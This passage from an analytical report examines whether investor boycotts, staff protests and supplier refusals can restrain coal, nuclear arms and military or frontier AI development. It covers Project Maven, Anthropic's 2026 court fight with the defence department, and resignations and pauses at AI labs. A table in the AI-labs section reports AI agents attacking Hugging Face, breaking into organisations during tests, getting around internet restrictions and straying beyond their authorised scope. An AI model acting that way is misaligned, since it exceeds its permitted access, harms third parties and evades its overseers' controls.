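Other studies of banks have found much smaller effects. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) examined banks' earlier promises to stop financing mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away summits to reach coal, and found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining. Green and Vallee suggest that banks did not keep those promises. They also cite work on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pushed some banks to drop certain customers. Those customers replaced all the lost loans because few banks were involved. The banks with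 coal policies, by contrast, had been providing 60% of the industry's debt.

Lenders can be an effective governance node if most of them refuse to lend, they keep their promises, and the borrower depends on outside money. Coal companies were suitable targets because mines and power stations are expensive to build and take decades to pay for themselves.

### Nuclear weapons and their only customers

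Campaigners have tracked the shareholders and lenders of nuclear weapons makers for over a decade in a series of reports called Don't Bank on the Bomb. The latest, *Investing in the Arms Race* (2026), by PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), found that 301 financial institutions had significant ties to 25 producers between January 2023 and September 2025. The institutions held $709 billion in shares and bonds and had provided just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting.

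Far fewer institutions exclude nuclear weapons producers. The latest full count, Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Moving Away from Mass Destruction* (2023), lists 109 with some restriction, up from 35 in 2014. Only 55 of them refused all involvement. The other 54 left loopholes, some of which allowed considerable investment.

In early 2025, Salisbury CND's *New Don't Bank on the Bomb report launched today* reported that the number of institutions with significant exposure had fallen by a quarter since 2021, when a treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect. But the next Don't Bank on the Bomb report showed a rise from 260 to 301. The value of shares and bonds increased by more than $195 billion, although some of this probably came from higher share prices rather than new purchases.

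Even a much larger boycott might achieve little, because these companies sell to governments that have already decided to buy. PAX and ICAN put the potential value of outstanding nuclear weapons contracts at $75 billion or more for Honeywell, $28 billion for General Dynamics and $16 billion for Northrop Grumman. Contracts of this size reassure lenders and give the companies money to invest without borrowing.

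Governments can also cover any extra cost. If exclusion raised the interest on $5 billion of a producer's debt by one percentage point, far more than the model predicts, the producer would pay $50 million more a year. It could try to recover that in the price of a contract worth $16 billion. A coal plant can't pass on extra costs as easily because it competes with gas, wind and solar power.

If private finance did become unavailable, the state could provide the money or take over the work. Britain returned the company that makes its nuclear warheads to full public ownership in 2021, for reasons unrelated to investors. The French government owns shares in Airbus, Safran and Thales. Bechtel, another large contractor, is privately owned, so ordinary investors have no shares in it to sell.

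Exclusion is more likely to work on companies for which nuclear work is a sideline, as cluster bombs were for Textron. Textron gave up cluster bombs, but it remains on campaigners' lists as one of the 25 companies in the 2026 report.

### Voting instead of selling

Berk and van Binsbergen think that investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and vote. An investor who sells because she cares about the harm will usually sell to somebody who cares less, leaving the company's managers with one fewer critic among the shareholders. Voting also takes less money than exclusion. Half the votes are enough to replace a board, while Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that exclusion needs over 80% of the market.

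Green and Vallee cite a 2022 paper by Broccardo and colleagues that also favours voting, on the grounds that companies can easily replace capital. A small shareholder who votes to end a harmful product gives up very little. If ending it would cost the company $100 million and she owns a millionth of the shares, her part of the loss is $100. She might gladly pay that to prevent a serious harm, even if she would never vote to give it up for a small improvement.

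Weapons makers are hard targets for this strategy as well. In 2023 the ten largest holders of nuclear weapons producers' shares and bonds were all American firms, according to Responsible Statecraft. They included Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which run many index funds. A campaign would have to win over some of these firms to get near a majority. Governments can also limit what shareholders do. Britain, for example, holds a special share in BAE Systems that protects the company from foreign control.

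Investors who manage other people's money also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in those people's interests. In 1984 an English court ruled against union-appointed trustees of the mineworkers' pension fund who wanted to stop it from investing overseas or in industries that competed with coal. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform in England and Wales, said in 2014 that pension trustees could take ethical concerns into account if they had good reason to think the members shared them and if there was no risk of significant financial harm to the fund.

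American law is stricter for workplace pensions, and fiduciary duty can restrict how investors vote their shares as well as whether they sell them. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting the environmental and social aims of BlackRock, one of its investment managers, influence their pension plan. BlackRock's votes as a shareholder were central to the case.

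The more effective exclusion is, the harder it is for trustees to reconcile with their fiduciary duty. If exclusion raises a company's cost of capital, it also raises the expected return for whoever holds the shares. A pension fund that excludes the company would therefore lose little if the effect were small, but its members would miss out on higher returns if the effect were large enough to do the company much harm. Investors can avoid this problem only if the people whose money they manage accept the loss, or if a law requires all investors to exclude the company.

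### Investors return to arms makers

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed many European investors' view of the arms industry. The Swedish bank SEB's asset manager had only recently stopped its funds from holding arms makers, but within weeks of the invasion it decided to let some funds invest in them again. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors began allowing many of its sustainable funds to hold companies involved in nuclear weapons programmes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits. PAX and ICAN describe a concerted push by arms producers and governments to give the industry more access to private money, but say many institutions have kept their old policies.

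In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, citing the threat from Russia. It had never possessed the weapons and wanted to be free to acquire them. Its withdrawal does not change the law elsewhere, but many exclusion policies rely on the convention as proof that the weapons are unacceptable, and that argument is harder to maintain if other states under threat also leave.

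Norway's sovereign wealth fund matters most because it is the world's largest, with about $2.3 trillion, and other investors copy its decisions. It excludes 14 companies, including Boeing, Airbus, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, for helping to produce nuclear weapons. The 14 companies had a combined market value of about $1 trillion in late 2025, according to the Bulgarian news site Investor.bg. Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister and a former head of NATO, pointed out that the country pays some of these companies large sums for fighter jets and frigates while treating the much smaller returns on their shares as unethical.

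His ministry had rejected a proposal to readmit arms makers as recently as May 2025. In August the fund sold its shares in the American company Caterpillar because the Israeli army used its bulldozers to demolish Palestinian property. The Trump administration objected to the sale. Forbes Hrvatska's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine* reports that on 4 November parliament ordered a review of the ethical rules and suspended recommendations for further sales on ethical grounds for about a year. The fund keeps more than half of its assets in the United States, so angering the American government could cost it money.

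In 2026 the review committee proposed keeping the ban on nuclear weapons producers but exempting companies based in Norway's allies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear states, according to HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*. American, British and French companies could therefore return to the fund, while the Indian company L&T would stay excluded. The committee also wants to let the fund invest in makers of weapons that Norway needs for its own defence, and to drop a test of whether buyers use weapons in line with humanitarian law. It warned that other countries increasingly see ethical exclusions as political acts and may retaliate.

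The Norwegian Red Cross said investing in nuclear weapons would signal to the world that they were acceptable. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, had already questioned whether buying equipment that a country needs is the same as investing in nuclear weapons. But the minority Labour government would have enough support to pass the changes if it adopted them. Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring* reports that parliament is expected to vote in mid-2027, and the existing exclusions apply until then.

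## Military AI: refusals by Google's staff and by Anthropic

Arms makers can usually replace a shareholder who leaves, but AI researchers are scarcer. People who build AI have twice refused the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2018 Google's employees pressured the company into giving up a military contract. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, rejected terms the department wanted, and the government tried to cut the company off from much of its business.

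### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google joined as a subcontractor. Its share was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, but leaked internal emails included a projection of $250 million a year if the work grew.

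Google's involvement became public in March 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) records that 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it the next month. About 4,000 eventually signed, a little under 5% of the workforce, and around a dozen people resigned. The letter asked Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. The signatories answered that the military could easily use the same software to help choose targets.

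In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It then published AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and similar tasks. In October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. JEDI was a much larger contract than Maven, but Google also lacked some of the required security certifications and might not have won.

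### Maven after Google

The department found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for the military and intelligence agencies, reportedly took over Google's part, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. By February 2024 American officers were using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, a use Google's staff had feared. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for a version called the Maven Smart System. The department raised the limit a year later to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version too.

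Google's departure may have delayed Maven, since few companies were as good at image recognition. But Google kept working until its contract ended, which gave the department nine months' warning. Any delay was too short to stop the project from growing.

Google gradually returned to military work. In 2022 it won a share of the cloud contract that replaced JEDI, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and another executive announced the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share their values should work with them. In 2019 Hassabis had said that researchers who disliked a company's work should "vote with their feet", which Belfield quotes at the start of his paper.

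### Why Google's staff had bargaining power

Belfield asked why AI workers had won several disputes and whether they would keep winning. He defined bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or withstanding harm to oneself. He then applied five factors from research on labour relations.

| Factor | Belfield's view in 2020 | Later events |
|---|---|---|
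| Products | Favoured staff, because online services need constant upkeep and consumer companies fear bad publicity | Maven went to Palantir, which sells to large clients |
| Structure of bargaining | Favoured employers, because few staff had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements | Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests over an Israeli contract |
| Technology of production | Favoured staff, because companies depended on people with rare skills | Still true of leading researchers |
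| Labour market | Favoured staff, because demand exceeded supply | Pay for top researchers soared, but Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong | Apparently weaker |

Belfield considered the last two factors the most uncertain. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, and universities were training more. On commitment, he cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He warned that newcomers who hadn't attended the same small conferences might be less united.

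The warning about unity seems to have been right. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, reports some evidence that AI companies have taken on more military work with less resistance from staff. This evidence is tentative because it comes from reports outside academic journals. Demand for leading researchers remained high over the same period, but scarcity gives workers power only if they are willing to refuse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition with China probably made some of them less willing to refuse.

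Belfield's factors also measure power over an employer, which is different from power over a technology. In an appendix, he treats military AI as a game between employees, managers and the government, in which nothing changes unless all three agree. This describes what happened inside Google. But the government could hire another company whose employees didn't object, and Google's staff had no veto there. Belfield did say that activism had only "temporarily paused" the relationship between the military and technology companies.

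He describes a boycott that had some effect on another institution. In April 2018, 50 researchers promised to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed it was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. A university can't easily replace its collaborators abroad, so the threat was serious. But Hanwha could still hire other engineers, and KAIST gave up little if it had never planned to build the weapons.

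### Anthropic's two limits

The department's officers were already relying on Claude by the time the department quarrelled with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic allowed the department to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people by itself.

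These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The department hadn't treated the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

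Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government didn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might let somebody sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

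Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, the immediate dispute was about who would decide on such uses, not about a use the department had planned.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The company received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

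### The replacement suppliers

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The agreement nevertheless let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and described the limits largely by citing existing law and policy. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly already accepted the "all lawful uses" term.

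In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the two companies' terms did differ. Anthropic would have forbidden both uses even if they were lawful, whereas a limit that depends on law and department policy can disappear when the government changes them.

### What a government can do to a supplier

The government had several ways to respond to Anthropic, some of them far harsher than buying from somebody else.

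| Measure | Effect on the supplier | Use against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Loses the department's business | Used, and nobody disputed the department's right to do this |
| Order to all federal agencies | Loses civilian government business too | Used, but the California court stopped agencies from enforcing it |
| Designation under a 2010 law | Excluded from contracts for national security systems | Used, but the California court struck it down |
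| Designation under a 2018 law | Excluded from the department's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | Used, and an appeals court upheld it |
| Ban on contractors' dealings | Loses private customers that also sell to the military | Announced, but the California court found no authority for it |
| Defense Production Act | Must accept government orders | Threatened only |
| Civil and criminal penalties | Punished for not helping with the phase-out | Threatened only |

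Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Wilfully disobeying is a crime. Presidents have used the act for weapons and, in 2020, for ventilators.

It isn't clear that the Act could have removed Anthropic's limits. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. It could also have argued that a version of Claude without those limits was a product it didn't sell. The government could have answered that no supplier may use its standard terms to defeat the purpose of the Act. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court ruled on these arguments. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that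 his two threats contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger.

A president who acts without a statute has weaker legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to keep them running during a strike, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

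### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her that month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

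The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Government lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Lin also found Michael's friendly email hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as hostile.

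The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation made under the 2018 law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply in wartime. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

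Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different results mainly to the laws' different definitions of the risk. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his opinion that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained Claude and could supply changed versions.

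Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of sabotage better, since a saboteur doesn't normally disclose in the contract what the product won't do. But the majority also had a real concern, because a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks may not be able to predict every case in which it will refuse, and a soldier could discover one at a bad moment.

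The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed the designation to Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term. The majority's view is worse for other suppliers because it allows a refusal itself to help justify exclusion, while Lin's ruling bars the government from punishing a company for explaining its refusal in public.

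In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

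### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Companies routinely attach conditions to what they sell, and a customer who dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere. Anthropic had tested Claude and had good reason to know where it failed. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the supplier may have to live with having sold a system for a job it couldn't do. A lawful use can also be unwise, particularly where the law predates the technology. And if a government can label any company a security risk for keeping its limits, customers and the public have little reason to trust a developer's safety promises.

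The government's best argument is that voters elected the president and Congress and can remove them, whereas Amodei is unelected. A supplier with worse principles might refuse to let the army use its software to defend an ally that its owner disliked. Officers also need to know in advance that a tool will be available for any lawful order. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it.

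The democratic argument shows that the department may insist on its own terms and buy from whoever accepts them, but not that it may stop a maker of office software from using Claude because that company also sells to the navy. Anthropic wasn't blocking military policy, since OpenAI and xAI were ready to supply the department.

If every capable developer had set the same limits, the government could not have turned to another supplier, and a few executives really would have held a veto over military policy. The case for compulsion would then be much stronger. The democratic objection therefore grows as refusals become more effective, and is weakest when the customer can easily find a substitute. Congress could resolve much of this by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind every supplier, and the people who set them would answer to voters.

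This objection applies less to Google's employees, because they were mostly withholding their own work, which no government or employer was entitled to. But they also asked Google to promise that the whole company would stay out of warfare, including colleagues who wanted to do military work, and that request was closer to Anthropic's position.

### What the refusals changed

Google's refusal changed who built Maven and, until 2025, the terms on which Google would do military work. It had no publicly visible effect on what the Defense Department built.

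Anthropic's refusal has so far had a similar result. The military kept using Claude during the phase-out, including in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to press reports, Palantir had by then built Claude into Maven. The models already on the department's systems needed no maintenance from their supplier, unlike ASML's machines in Chinese factories, so the dispute did not suddenly end their use. The department set itself a 30 September deadline to remove them. In November Michael said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

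He also said that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits in the court records. If he is right, the department lost more by Anthropic's refusal than those records suggest. Either way, OpenAI's terms may be the most important result. Altman might not have written any limits into the agreement if Anthropic hadn't made them a public issue, although he said they had long been OpenAI's principles too.

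The refusal could have cost Anthropic far more than the $200 million agreement. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's ruling removed the broadest measures, and Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors might have gone bankrupt before any court ruled. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so the next supplier may be less willing to refuse even though Anthropic survived.

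The government was more accommodating about a product it couldn't easily replace. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and offered government agencies access. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency, part of the department that had banned Anthropic, began using the model. Anthropic had more bargaining power over Mythos than over Claude Gov, but chose to supply Mythos.

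## AI laboratories: staff and investors from 2023 to 2026

In the dispute over Claude, a laboratory's executives refused a customer. A laboratory's researchers and investors could also refuse its executives, since no company can train frontier models without skilled people and a great deal of money. In 2023 both groups overturned the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive within five days, but neither was trying to stop any research.

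### OpenAI in November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI at the time, and investors in its commercial arm had no vote on who ran it. On Friday 17 November four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples.

The directors never claimed that they had acted because of a dangerous advance in AI, though many outsiders assumed so. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had withheld information from them and had more than once described OpenAI's safety procedures inaccurately.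 Her complaint was that the directors couldn't trust what he told them, including about safety, which is narrower than a claim that he was building something too dangerous.

Investors began pressing for Altman's return that weekend. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a new research unit. On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and only one of the four directors would stay.

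The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it was unlikely to pay that much if the staff left. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's silence probably mattered too, and nobody can say how many would have signed without the sale.

In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about it either way. So the directors had planned the removal without asking what employees, the people they most depended on, would do.

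The staff's threat was credible because Microsoft would have paid them to continue the same work. Researchers who want a project to stop have no equivalent offer, because a rival laboratory that hires them will want them to build something similar.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, Willison gave the total as 1,324.

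The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). They feared that AI systems that do AI research would advance faster than people could understand or control them. They wanted the option of slowing down later, and none of them promised to withhold work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

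The letter also had support from management. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. OpenAI had already called in June for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern was widespread and respectable inside the companies, but not of what staff would do if their employers disagreed with them.

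### The September resignations

Some AI researchers have resigned in protest. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in a letter for better protection for whistleblowers (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a warning that "the world is in peril", though he didn't say exactly why he was leaving (CNN, 2026).

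Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention. He accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and his announcement had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon wrote. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science.

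Others left in the following weeks. Joe Benton quit Anthropic, saying that nobody could oversee its models at the scale on which it was training them. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. His resignation is the clearest case of a worker withholding his contribution to faster AI. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called for a change of culture in his resignation essay and doubted that new rules would be enough. Mowshowitz quotes the essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

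On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to NDTV, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI joined him in supporting outside access to their systems for safety checks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each laboratory should set its own pace. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax".

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes several changes at OpenAI for which employees claim some credit. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company based its policy positions on what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives also faced political pressure, so it is uncertain how much the staff influenced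 these changes.

OpenAI also fired three researchers on 1 October, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says that the three worked on safety and that the reasons they reported being given were weak and different for each. OpenAI later referred to a more serious breach of trust but did not say what it was.

Wiblin thinks pressure from staff works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear losing researchers who decide they are working for the wrong side. As an example of its limits, he describes Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law. When the draft leaked, critics objected that it would stop states from halting dangerous models. The company agreed to rewrite part of it but, by his account, not the part about who could order a halt.

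### Which pauses staff can claim

The companies stopped some work in 2026. According to their announcements and press reports, each interruption was connected to something an AI system had done.

| Date made public | What stopped or was put off | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of one kind of training on its latest models, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July |
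| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests |
| 25 September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

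No company has attributed a pause to demands from its staff, but staff may still have had some influence. Employees found and reported many of the problems, and executives who had just seen a thousand people sign a letter may have acted sooner. But the same incidents also alarmed the staff, so the order of events doesn't show whether executives were responding to the incidents or to staff pressure.

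Staff had not won a lasting halt by late November. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives at both companies were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers were still asking for a pause in training.

### Quitting or staying

That autumn, people who agreed about the danger began to argue over what a worried employee should do. Under one proposal, SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), an employee who thinks her company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and tell journalists and governments why.

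The writer Scott Alexander opposed this in a post called *Against SURA*. He supports campaigning for a global pause but wants to keep a backup plan in case it fails. Under that plan, the more careful companies would build dangerous systems first, with as long a lead as possible, and use that time to make them safe. The plan requires careful people inside those companies.

Some people want researchers who fear a catastrophe to stay at AI companies because their replacements may be less worried. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers have this fear. If all 200 leave and the company replaces them from a pool in which one person in twenty shares it, the worried share falls from 20% to 1%. The company loses some months of work, and afterwards it has almost no researchers who would object to a dangerous decision.

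Critics reply that staying also has a downside, because worried researchers usually make the models better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues that the alternative plan amounts to openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build the dangerous system first.

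Coxon's resignation supports the case for resigning publicly. According to polling by David Shor that Mowshowitz quotes, the importance of AI to American voters rose as much in one week that September as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The resignation may also be hard to repeat. A commenter on LessWrong, in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, thinks Coxon must have found an interested journalist beforehand and timed his resignation to the newspaper's story. Later resignations with the same message would probably get less coverage.

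Some of the disagreement concerns companies more than individuals. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one laboratory stops its capability research, moves those researchers to safety and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. The company gives up less this way than in an unconditional halt. Irving admits that a conditional promise is in one way harder to keep, because executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped.

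### The case for organising

Later in November, Alexander proposed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that employees who stay should organise, though not necessarily in a formal union. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into different ways to organise. Alexander vouches for the organisers but doesn't say how many members the group has.

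He argues that AI researchers need the protection of labour law less than other workers do. A café chain can replace striking staff within days, but a company would want to negotiate with a dozen leading AI researchers who threatened to walk out, even if the law did not require it to. Firing them would also make national news.

An organisation could make companies keep their promises, such as their September promises to admit independent evaluators. It could also demand to know how much computing power goes to safety and make wrongful dismissals riskier. Alexander thinks it might even help well-meaning executives, because outsiders would be more likely to believe a promise if employees were ready to expose a breach.

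Alexander's boldest idea is an agreement between the staff of rival companies. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and says that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If they agreed, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still do so, but Alexander hopes governments would adopt such an agreement and extend it.

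Abu Baker has proposed that technical AI researchers at all the major companies in the United States and China strike for two weeks to a month and spend the time lobbying for an international pause. He invites criticism of the idea and isn't sure Chinese employees would take part. A company could wait for the strike to end, so its effect would depend on the threat of further strikes.

### Strikes under American labour law

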